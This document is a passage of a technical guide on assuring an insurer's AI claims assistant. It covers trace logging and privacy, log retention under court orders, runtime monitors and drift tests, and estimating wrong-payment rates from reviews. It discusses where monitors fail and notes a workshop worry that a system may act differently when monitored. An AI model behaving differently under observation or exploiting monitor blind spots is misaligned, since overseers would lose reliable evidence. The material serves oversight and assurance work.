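A full trace of an insurance claim may include a name, an address, bank details and photographs of the inside of someone's home. OpenTelemetry warns that model inputs and outputs are likely to contain personal data. Removing names may not be enough to make a trace anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents which found that the times and details of activity can help an outsider identify a user, even when the user's identifier reveals nothing.

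Redacting logs protects claimants but can also remove evidence. If the software deletes every name and account number, nobody can check whether the assistant paid the wrong person. The insurer could instead replace each account number with a code computed using a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so a reviewer can still see, for example, that 40 claims were paid into one account, but only the few people with the key can find out whose account it is.

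An insurer may need to delete a claimant's data without causing the log to fail its checks for deleted entries. One way is to encrypt each claim's personal details with a separate key, store them outside the log and put only a hash of the encrypted file in the log. To delete the details, the insurer destroys the key and every readable copy, which leaves the log intact. The insurer's lawyers would have to judge whether this legally counts as erasure.

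Access to logs can vary with the job. An engineer looking into slow replies needs times and versions but not the claimant's letter, which a claims handler needs to judge a payment. According to VDE's summary, the ISO draft lets outsiders see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The insurer should also log who opens a trace.

Some questions can be answered without individual traces. Clio, an Anthropic tool that Rao and colleagues discuss, groups conversations and shows analysts patterns of use instead of the conversations themselves. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary could show the insurer that storm claims have doubled, but it would probably miss 20 wrong payments scattered among 20,000 claims, because such tools protect privacy partly by hiding very small groups.

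How long to keep traces should depend on how long errors take to be found. For hazards whose harm is irreversible, the draft EN 18229-1 requires retention until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The insurer can apply the same reasoning to payments. If a quarter of confirmed errors are found more than 90 days after payment, deleting every trace at 90 days would destroy the evidence on those errors, which may differ from the ones staff notice quickly. Once the insurer has measured the delay, it could keep full traces for a year and the short records for longer.

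A court can override a company's schedule for deleting logs, as one did in a copyright case against OpenAI. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company and wanted chat records as evidence. On 13 May 2025 US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI normally removed those within 30 days, and objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, but not Enterprise customers or business users with an agreement that OpenAI store nothing.

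The general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. In November the judge ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The deleted records might have contained evidence, but most of the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, so both sides had a reasonable case. An insurer in the same position would be better placed if it had logged only the details it needed and had told claimants that a court can suspend deletion.

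Staff time usually costs more than storage. At the pace assumed for the test transcripts, staff would need about 1,670 hours to read one week's traces. If the text of a trace takes 200 kilobytes, the week's 20,000 claims produce 4 gigabytes, or about 200 gigabytes a year, which fits on a single inexpensive drive. Photographs take much more space, but the insurer already keeps them in its claims files, so the trace needs only a hash and a reference. Logging can also slow the system down, as the ISO draft notes.

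## Detecting when a system has left the conditions it was tested for

The insurer tested release 3 on typed English claims under household policies. Staff may later find in the log that the assistant also paid a claim in Polish, but by then the payment has been made. A runtime monitor checks claims as they arrive, or soon after, so that staff can take over a claim or withdraw the release. Its alarms are also evidence of whether two assumptions in the assurance case hold: that claims outside the operating domain go to staff, and that at most a fifth of claims include photographs.

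### What each kind of monitor checks

| What the monitor checks | Example for the claims assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The claim is in English and under a household policy | An odd claim that satisfies every rule |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The text or photograph is unlike those in the training data | A familiar-looking claim that the assistant misjudges |
| Changes in the input stream | The share of claims with photographs has doubled | A single strange claim; a new policy wording |
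| Internal model signals | The model is unsure of its answer, or its internal activity is unusual | A confident mistake |
| Outcomes | Staff have reversed more payments than usual this month | Errors that nobody has found yet |

After a storm, a monitor that examines claims one at a time can miss an increase in the assistant's total errors on claims with photographs, because each claim may look ordinary. An outcome monitor could have detected the database's outdated policy wording only after staff rechecked some payments. A fixed rule that compared the retrieved edition with the one in force would have detected it on the first claim.

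Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that engineers can verify and certify fixed rules. Writing enough of them is difficult, since teams often use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the operating domain. Their example is software that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. When they wrote rules for the aircraft's position and angle, only 64% of the 12,212 images in a public training set satisfied them. The insurer can easily write a rule about language or policy type, but it would struggle to write one that recognises gradual damage.

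The simplest internal signal is the model's confidence in its own answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes also identifying the internal features on which the model's predictions rely, and discarding any prediction made when those features are absent. This would catch an image that looks valid but produces a confident answer for the wrong reasons. The paper cites guidance from Europe's aviation safety agency, which distinguishes monitoring of a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation, and it argues that the third still lacks a monitor. The insurer could try a similar check because it has its model's weights, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

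### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1% of the week's 20,000 claims, or 200, are outside the operating domain. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

200 × 0.90 = 180 correct alarms

19,800 × 0.05 = 990 false alarms

180 ÷ (180 + 990) ≈ 15%

Staff receive 1,170 alarms a week, about 15% of which are correct. At three minutes each, checking them takes about 59 hours, far less than the 1,000 hours needed to review every claim. But handlers may stop looking carefully when most alarms turn out to be false.

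Catching all 200 claims would barely help, since only 17% of the detector's alarms would then be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise the share to 48%. The share also depends on how common out-of-domain claims are. If a change to the insurer's website pushed 10% of claims outside the domain, 67% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The insurer can measure the 5% fairly easily by running the detector on its thousands of ordinary claims. The 90% is harder to measure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that nobody has a representative collection of the inputs a system was never meant to receive, so nobody can soundly establish how many of them an advanced detector would catch. For example, a catch rate measured on Polish claims may not hold for handwritten ones.

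Narrow rules are an exception. The same paper gives the example of a component for cars in Germany. If cars that have left the country account for half of all out-of-scope cases, and a location check catches 99% of them, the check catches at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. The insurer could make the same argument for a language check if it can defend its estimate of how many out-of-domain claims are in another language.

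Reading the claims that the detector did not flag is a slower way to find out what it misses. In the example, 20 of those 18,830 claims are out-of-domain, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one.

### Adding up the evidence from many claims

One slightly odd claim means little, but 50 in a row may mean that something has changed. Sequential drift tests add up this evidence as claims arrive. Many start from a conformal p-value, which ranks each new claim by how strange it is compared with earlier ones.

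First the insurer chooses a strangeness score, such as how far a claim is from the most similar claims in the training data. Suppose it has scores for 999 reference claims, and 29 of them are stranger than the new one, with no ties. Then

p = (29 + u) ÷ 1,000

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The new claim's p-value is therefore about 0.03, which is low because few reference claims are stranger. If nothing has changed, the new claim is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The claim then joins the reference set, and the next one arrives.

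A betting score, which starts at 1, combines the p-values. The software multiplies the score by 1.5 for each p-value below 0.5 and by 0.5 for any other, and it raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. P-values of 0.03, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.21 would take the score to 1.5, 2.25, 1.125 and about 1.69.

With no shift, half the p-values fall below 0.5 on average, so the average multiplier is

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

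This is a fair game, like betting on a coin at even odds. If the score reached 100 more than 1% of the time, a gambler who started with £1 and stopped at £100 would end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the test runs. For an alarm level of c, the limit is 1/c.

Now suppose a shift puts 80% of p-values below 0.5. The typical multiplier per claim becomes

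1.5^0.8 × 0.5^0.2 ≈ 1.204

and since 1.204 multiplied by itself 25 times is a little over 100, the alarm takes about 25 claims.

### What these guarantees assume

The 1% limit assumes that, without a shift, the claims are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Real claims routinely violate this assumption because pipes freeze in January and gardens flood in spring. The test may then raise an alarm that correctly detects a change in the claims but isn't useful, because the assistant handles frozen pipes well.

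The insurer must also fix the strangeness score, the alarm level and the way of betting without looking at the p-values they will be applied to. If it runs separate tests on ten types of claim, each with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 10%. If it adds every claim to the reference set, a slow drift gradually becomes part of what counts as normal and is harder to detect.

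The figure of 25 claims depends on when the shift begins. With no shift, the score stays constant on average, but only because rare lucky runs make it very large. In a typical run, it shrinks by about 13% per claim, since √(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.87. If the shift begins after 1,000 claims, the score has fallen so low that the alarm takes about 800 more. If the shift begins after a week of 20,000 claims, the alarm takes about 15,500 more, or most of another week.

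The usual remedy is to restart the score repeatedly. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure in effect starts a new score at every claim and adds them all together, so the total always includes a recent score that can respond to a shift. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews this and a related procedure, CUSUM, in versions built on conformal p-values. The guarantee becomes weaker, because it limits how often false alarms occur but not the chance of ever raising one. With an alarm level of c, at least c claims pass on average before the first false alarm. For the insurer, a level of 1,040,000 would allow about one false alarm a year, and the test would still detect the shift in the example within about 75 claims.

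### Testing for shifts that do harm

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that ignores harmless changes. It is designed to raise an alarm only when the model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the user chooses. An earlier method, the betting score on conformal p-values, came from Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman in 2003. Podkopaev and Ramdas contributed a way to monitor harmful increases in error directly, without raising the false-alarm rate with each check.

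Their method has three steps:

1. Use labelled test cases to calculate an upper limit on the model's original error rate.
2. As correct answers arrive for live cases, keep updating a lower limit on the current error rate.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance.

The lower limit has to hold at all times simultaneously. An ordinary statistical test is valid only for one look at a sample whose size the user fixed in advance. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated an ordinary limit as data came in, its rate of false alarms soon exceeded the intended 10%. An insurer that ran a standard test every Friday until it got a significant result would also raise too many false alarms.

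One test of the method used pictures of handwritten digits that had been blurred, moved sideways or covered with a zigzag. To a person, moving the digit is probably the least serious of these changes, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the model's performance. In a second test with three strengths of fog, only the thickest fog consistently did so. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would have raised needless alarms about most of these pictures.

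The method needs correct answers, which may come late. For the insurer, these are payments that staff have rechecked. The method detects large changes much sooner than small ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related test, the expected delay is longer when the error rate has risen less. In the fog experiment, a loss of five percentage points counted as significant, which is 50 times the insurer's limit of one wrong payment per 1,000 claims. A rise from one to two per 1,000 would be far harder to detect, so the insurer would do better to estimate the failure rate directly from its operating records.

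### WATCH and its results

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) modifies conformal p-values so that mild shifts in the inputs need not raise an alarm. Its method runs two tests side by side. The main test scores how far each prediction was from the correct answer, while the other uses only the inputs.

When the second test detects a change in the inputs, WATCH starts giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the current ones. After a storm, for example, it would compare new claims mainly with earlier storm claims. If the errors are no larger than that comparison predicts, the main score stays low. Unlike the simple example, WATCH also divides its stake between low p-values, high p-values and not betting, so it can detect when cases become more ordinary than expected.

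The two tests together help to identify the cause:

| Input test | Main test | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | A mild shift that the model can handle | More claims from a familiar region |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Inputs too far from anything in the reference set | A flood of dictated claims |
| Detects nothing | Alarm | The correct answers have changed | A new edition of the policy wording |

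Prinster and colleagues measured how many cases each of three methods needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and answers, averaging over 200 runs. Each method had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary conformal test | Test by Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475–537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603–608 |
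| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803–813 |

WATCH detected changes more than three times as fast as the method that tracks errors directly. The ordinary conformal test was just as fast, so the speed did not come from WATCH's reweighting, which instead reduces needless alarms. On the medical data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases in a way that left the predictions as reliable as before. Only the ordinary test raised an alarm. On small photographs, WATCH raised an alarm for the most severe change in brightness but not for slight or moderate ones.

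The advantage also shrinks when the aim is to limit the rate of false alarms rather than prevent them altogether. With that guarantee, WATCH took 143 cases on the superconductor data and the competing method took 193, but on the bicycle data they were about the same, at 156 and 154. The competing method needed much more computing time.

The latest version of the paper corrects a theorem that had omitted an assumption about how new cases may depend on the order of earlier ones. The researchers found the omission while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory, and they report that the omission does not affect the experiments.

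WATCH would need adapting for the claims assistant. Its main test requires the correct answer for each case. The experiments used tables of numbers and small images, and Prinster and colleagues list large general-purpose models and agents as future work.

Rare errors are also hard to detect. If the strangeness score is the size of the payment error, nearly every claim scores zero, and the random number u determines its p-value. If wrong payments rise from one to five per 1,000, the share of p-values below 0.5 rises only from 50% to 50.2%, and the simple betting score keeps shrinking, as it does when nothing has changed. A bet that wins only on extremely small p-values would work better, but the insurer would have to choose it in advance.

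### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Because correct answers are scarce, many monitors detect unfamiliar inputs instead, a method called out-of-distribution detection. This is based on the belief that a model does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is an unreliable way to catch a model's errors, because a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong. They used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect detector, which flagged every image from outside the training distribution and no others. When the outside images showed kinds of object the model had never learned, the detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed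 a larger share when the outside images were instead ones that had been brightened, blurred or altered by an attacker. It also rejected many correct answers.

They add that there is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When they brightened a set of photographs in steps, one image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at the first step and to 55.2% at the second, but nothing in the photographs determines the step at which they become unfamiliar.

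Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors do not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. One type measures whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to choose. Another measures whether the model's internal features are far from those it produced in training. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs has no reason to learn what aeroplanes look like, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane shares whatever features it uses to tell the two animals apart.

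In their tests on photographs, detectors of the first type wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, the same rate as the insurer's hypothetical detector, and missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. If the insurer's detector caught 40% of the 200 out-of-domain claims, it would find 80, and only 7% of its alarms would be right. The results for text were worse. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag more than 95% of the examples from one new dataset and 92% from a second. If the insurer's detector caught only 5% of out-of-domain claims, 1% of its alarms would be right, no better than choosing claims at random.

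Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- **Training the model to be unsure about selected outsiders** improved detection in most of their tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures.
- **Adding an "anything else" category** worked only for outsiders similar to those used in training. A model that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters.
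- **Using a larger model** helped slowly. Even the largest one they tried gave some familiar and unfamiliar images features that could not be told apart.
- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters** became less useful as training data increased, since more data makes the model surer of its parameters without teaching it about outsiders.

They advise deciding first whether a system should cope with a change or report it. The insurer wants the assistant to cope with blurred photographs, so an alarm for each one would be a nuisance.

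### What can be said for these monitors

Guérin and colleagues would keep the techniques but judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, whether or not the inputs were familiar. They also found that a monitor improves slightly if its builders leave out training examples that the model gets wrong. This raised one monitor's average catch rate from 75% to 77%.

Dario and colleagues offer a second reply to the 2025 critique, though they do not name it. They argue that different monitors catch different problems and should be used together. In their runway test, the model made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 images. They tried a rule-based monitor for the aircraft's position, an input monitor for properties such as brightness, and an internal monitor that rejected an image if the values inside the model fell outside their usual range. Every figure in the table is a percentage of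 all images. The last column gives the errors that rejecting the same number of images at random would stop.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors remaining | Correct results rejected | Errors stopped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Input properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal signals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

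Together the monitors stopped nearly half the errors, and their individual gains almost added up, which supports the claim that they catch different errors. But they also rejected images the model had got right, and these made up 31.1% of all images. The internal monitor was almost twice as good as chance at picking out errors, while the rules and the input monitor were little better than chance.

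The ranking reversed when the researchers damaged the images. Under heavy noise, the model failed on 81.6% of images. The input monitor rejected every one, while the internal monitor stopped errors on only 4.7%. An internal monitor depends on the same model that the noise has disrupted. Dario and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out obviously abnormal inputs first, then using internal signals for the rest. They concede that the combined monitors still reject too many inputs for safety-critical use.

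Unfamiliar inputs should also be flagged because the system hasn't been tested on them, whether or not it is likely to make errors. The insurer has no test results for claims in Polish, so those claims should go to staff however well the assistant might handle them. A simple check of each claim's language is better for this than a general detector of unfamiliar inputs, because the insurer can measure how well the check works. The general detector is then a backup for unusual inputs that no rule covers.

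### Baselines, drift and missing answers

Practitioners report that they lack much of what these methods need. NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) is based on three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and on a review of 87 papers. It sorts the problems into gaps, which have received too little attention, and barriers, which are known obstacles.

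One gap is the lack of performance baselines. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established how a system performed at the start, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review when performance moved away from that level. Drift is another barrier, and one participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Monitoring is also limited by a lack of ground truth. A paper that Rao and colleagues quote describes correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Tracking performance over long periods is difficult too, because some declines become visible only after months of extra logging.

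These findings record opinions. The review began with 23 papers and grew through their citations and participants' suggestions, so the papers are not a representative sample. The report also doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or which monitors work best, but it does suggest that the insurer's difficulties are common. Participants also worried that a system may act differently when it is monitored.

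NIST's 9 March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor as an open question. Sequential tests partly resolve it, because their false-alarm limits hold however often someone checks the results. But they don't determine how often staff should recheck payments to supply the correct answers.

The baseline is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the insurer can do it before launch. It can save and hash the reference claims, record the expected share of each claim type, and write down the alarm levels with the reasons for them. Each alarm then needs a log entry with the monitor's version, the claim or period concerned, what staff found and what they did. Without the findings, nobody can later work out what share of alarms were right.

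A named person should decide whether to update the baseline. Once edition 7 of the policy wording is in force, a monitor that still compares payments with those made under edition 6 may raise alarms every week, and staff will learn to ignore it. If the software refreshes the baseline automatically each month, it may treat a slow rise in overpayments as normal. The head of claims should approve each new baseline after staff have rechecked a sample of the payments in it, and the insurer should keep the old one so that a reviewer can compare the two.

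## Estimating the failure rate from operating records

A drift alarm can show that the claims have changed, but not how many payments are wrong. To estimate that, staff re-examine a random sample of claims from the operating log and count the errors. Since the limit is one wrong payment per 1,000 claims, even a large sample may contain no errors, and the insurer then has to work out how strongly that result supports the conclusion that the system meets the limit.

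### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the true error rate is p and each reviewed claim is an independent random draw. The chance that one claim is correct is 1 − p, so the chance that n claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The insurer looks for the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

To support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the insurer needs 2,995 reviews that find no failures, or about 150 hours of work at three minutes each. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, a sample this large would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the assistant has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on what the insurer knew beforehand.

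If the insurer wants to allow one error, it needs about 4,740 reviews, the number that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

for p = 0.001. It has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it stops at 2,995 when the sample is clean and otherwise carries on to 4,740, an assistant exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A good system will often fail either test. An assistant with half the permitted error rate would complete 2,995 reviews without an error only 22% of the time, and would pass the longer test about 31% of the time.

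Errors also tend to come in groups, as they did when the database supplied an outdated policy wording. Because the insurer sampled last month's claims at random, the bound for that month is still valid. A forecast for next month needs the stronger assumptions that conditions stay the same and that one error doesn't make others more likely. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 linked responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

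### When reviewers make mistakes

If reviewers notice only 80% of wrong payments, an error rate of one in 1,000 looks like 0.8 in 1,000, and the insurer needs about 3,740 clean reviews. It can estimate the detection rate by planting known errors among the claims under review. But if staff catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the number of clean reviews needed to about 4,160. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

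Reviewers can also flag correct payments as wrong, which matters a great deal if the reviewer is a language model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate of flags:

flag rate at the limit = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × limit

Suppose the model catches 80% of wrong payments and flags 1% of correct ones. It would then flag 1.079% of claims from an assistant exactly at the limit and 1% from a perfect assistant. The insurer would need at least 46,000 model reviews to tell the two assistants apart reliably, even if it knew both of the model's rates exactly. To measure the 1% rate precisely enough, staff would have to label about 43,000 claims, far more than the 2,995 they would need without the model.

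The method is better suited to looser limits. One comparison by Feng and colleagues uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from a model. The insurer would do better to use the model as a filter, as with the test transcripts, and have staff confirm every flag. Checking the roughly 200 flags from a week's 20,000 claims would take about ten hours at three minutes each. False alarms would take up staff time but wouldn't be counted as failures, and the insurer would only have to allow for errors that the model or the staff missed.

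*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* proposes a stricter rule, which assumes that every wrong label hides a failure and adds the labelling error rate to the measured failure rate. In its example, a component that recognises stop signs may miss at most two in 1,000, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. It must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images if the labels are perfect, and fewer than 64 if one label in 1,000 is wrong. Under this rule, an insurer whose reviewers misjudge one claim in 1,000 reaches its maximum allowed failure rate before counting any measured failures.

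### A new release every two weeks

Suppose staff review 1,000 claims a week and the engineers release a new model every two weeks. Each version then gets 2,000 reviews, and even if all are clean, they support an upper bound of only about 1.5 wrong payments per 1,000. Releasing every three weeks would give each version 3,000 reviews, just enough to meet the limit if all are clean.

The insurer could also pool 4,000 clean reviews from two versions, which would give a bound of 0.75 per 1,000. That bound is valid for the service over those four weeks, but it doesn't show that the current version is within the limit, because the older one may have had a lower failure rate.

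Evidence from an old version therefore applies to a new one only if there is reason to think the old reviews still hold. Zhao separates changes to the system, to its use and to the way people judge its results, because each undermines a different part of the evidence. A new model may make different mistakes. After a storm, the insurer may only have to adjust the old results for the new mix of claims. If the policy wording changes, reviewers may have to judge old payments again.

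For a new model, a direct comparison is probably the best evidence. Engineers can run releases 3 and 4 on the same 20,000 recent claims, with payments switched off, and staff need to examine only the claims on which the two disagree. If there are 60 of these, the work takes three hours. The comparison is useful because

error rate of release 4 ≤ error rate of release 3 + rate of new errors

where a new error is a claim that release 3 got right and release 4 gets wrong. Suppose release 3 was in service for five weeks and had 5,000 clean reviews, and the comparison finds no new errors. With 97.5% confidence in each part, the first rate is at most 0.74 per 1,000 and the second at most 0.18. Release 4 therefore makes at most 0.92 wrong payments per 1,000, with 95% confidence overall.

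The insurer can't extend this chain indefinitely, because every release adds another allowance for new errors. The comparison also covers only past claims, which were filed before claimants had adapted to the new release.

### Starting from development evidence

The bounds so far ignore everything the insurer learned while building the assistant. Bayesian inference includes it as a prior, a statement of how likely different error rates are before anyone sees the operating data. Suppose the development file justifies 90% confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000, and that otherwise the rate is at least one in 1,000. After n clean reviews, the confidence that the assistant meets its limit is at least

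θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the starting confidence (0.9), ε is one in 10,000 and p is one in 1,000. A run of 1,000 clean reviews has a 90.5% chance at the lower rate and a 36.8% chance at the higher one:

(0.9 × 0.905) ÷ (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 95.7%

The result depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Starting confidence | Confidence after 1,000 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for 95% |
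|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 830 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |

With a weak prior, the insurer needs more reviews than the 2,995 it would need with no prior. This can happen because the two methods define confidence differently.

Few people could defend a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible error rate. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the part they can defend, such as the 90%, and finds the least favourable prior consistent with it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) proved what this prior looks like. For a clean record, it puts the 90% at an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. Rates between those two would meet the limit and so help the claim, while a clean record would soon rule out much higher rates. The insurer therefore doesn't have to justify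 the assumption about what happens "otherwise", because the formula already covers the worst case.

Because this method is cautious, no number of clean reviews can support a claim stricter than one in 10,000, which the prior gives no reason to believe, and a single error can sharply reduce confidence. If the insurer also rules out error rates below one in a million, one error in 1,000 reviews cuts the guaranteed confidence from 95.7% to about 2%. This happens because the prior allows that a good assistant might almost never err, in which case even one error is strong evidence of a bad assistant. If the insurer could show that the rate was either exactly one in 10,000 or exactly one in 1,000, its confidence after the same error would be 69%.

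The level of detail in the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analysed a car's safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Until a failure occurred, it made no difference whether the log distinguished the two. After one failure, an assessor who didn't know its type could regain 95% confidence with enough clean decisions, but an assessor with the same prior beliefs who knew the type never could. The vaguer log made the monitor look better than the evidence justified. Recovery became possible when the assessor who knew the type could also justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. The insurer should therefore record whether each wrong payment was a misjudged claim, a duplicate or a fraud.

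### What could justify the prior

Zhao and colleagues say the starting confidence should come mainly from history: the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved as good as expected. The insurer has no such history. To confirm that one earlier release had an error rate of at most one in 10,000, it would have needed about 30,000 reviews of that release that found no errors. Its 2,000 test claims don't help much, since a perfect score on them supports only an error rate of at most 1.5 per 1,000.

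A strong prior is easiest to justify for a simple safeguard that engineers can check by ordinary means. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop. For the insurer, it could be the payment service's rule blocking a second payment under the same claim number. Proof that the rule works would justify high confidence that those duplicate payments are blocked, but not that the assistant judges claims correctly.

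When experts have to supply the number, Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to elicit it and repeating the calculation with other defensible values. If the insurer's experts could defend any value from 50% to 90%, the result after 1,000 clean reviews ranges from 71% to 95.7%, and the insurer should report that range. The insurer must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, so reviews from a trial that helped to set the prior can't also count among the 1,000.

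A prior can also express the belief that a new release is no worse than the old one. Suppose the insurer has its 90% prior for release 3, 2,000 clean reviews of that release, and 99% confidence that release 4 is no worse. By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, it has 96.9% confidence that release 4 meets the limit before anyone has reviewed any of that release's payments. If it is only 90% confident that release 4 is no worse, its confidence that release 4 meets the limit falls to 85%. The old reviews do not reduce the 10% doubt that the new release is worse. The insurer then needs about 1,320 clean reviews of release 4 to reach 95%, more than the 830 it would need if it could apply its original prior directly to release 4.

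*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) found a similarly modest benefit for an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer was no worse, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. An insurer that wants to rely on old reviews should therefore focus on comparing the two releases, because the strength of that comparison matters more than the number of old reviews.

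### Weighting by how often each case occurs

A random sample from the operating log, unlike tests and targeted reviews, needs no weighting, because common claims appear in it as often as they occur in use. Zhao contrasts testing to find faults, which favours difficult cases, with testing to estimate reliability, which has to reflect ordinary use. He cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

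The insurer might review 1,000 claims with photographs and 1,000 without, because photographs cause more trouble. Suppose staff find two wrong payments in the first group and none in the second. The raw rate is one per 1,000, but only a fifth of all claims include photographs:

0.2 × 2 per 1,000 + 0.8 × 0 per 1,000 = 0.4 per 1,000

If a storm doubles the share of claims with photographs, the estimate rises to 0.8 per 1,000 without any new reviews. Both estimates are very uncertain, since finding no errors in 1,000 reviews of claims without photographs is consistent with an error rate of up to three per 1,000 in that group.

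The same weighting explains why one model can suit one user and not another. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. A user with nine-tenths of their tasks like the first set and the rest like the second could expect about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix could expect about 59%.

### Why attacks break the calculation

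All these calculations assume that future claims resemble random draws from the claims that staff reviewed, but an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose the assistant approves any invoice with a certain unusual layout, and one honest claim in a million has that layout. A sample of 2,995 claims would have a 0.3% chance of including one. A repair firm that discovered the flaw could use the layout on every invoice, and 100 such claims a week would be five times the insurer's allowance. The error rate would rise from within the limit to at least five per 1,000, even though the assistant hadn't changed.

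Reviews can still measure how much fraud succeeded last month, if staff recognise it, but forecasting fraud needs other evidence. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate argument. The insurer should do the same and apply the clean-sample bound only to honest claims. It allows 12 wrong payments a week on those claims, or 0.6 per 1,000, and needs about 4,990 clean reviews to support that rate. The limit on fraud has to be supported by attack tests and by controls outside the model, such as the monthly cap on payments to each repair firm.

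### How the method has worked for driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the best-documented case of estimating a rare failure rate from operating records. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the US research institute RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would need

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

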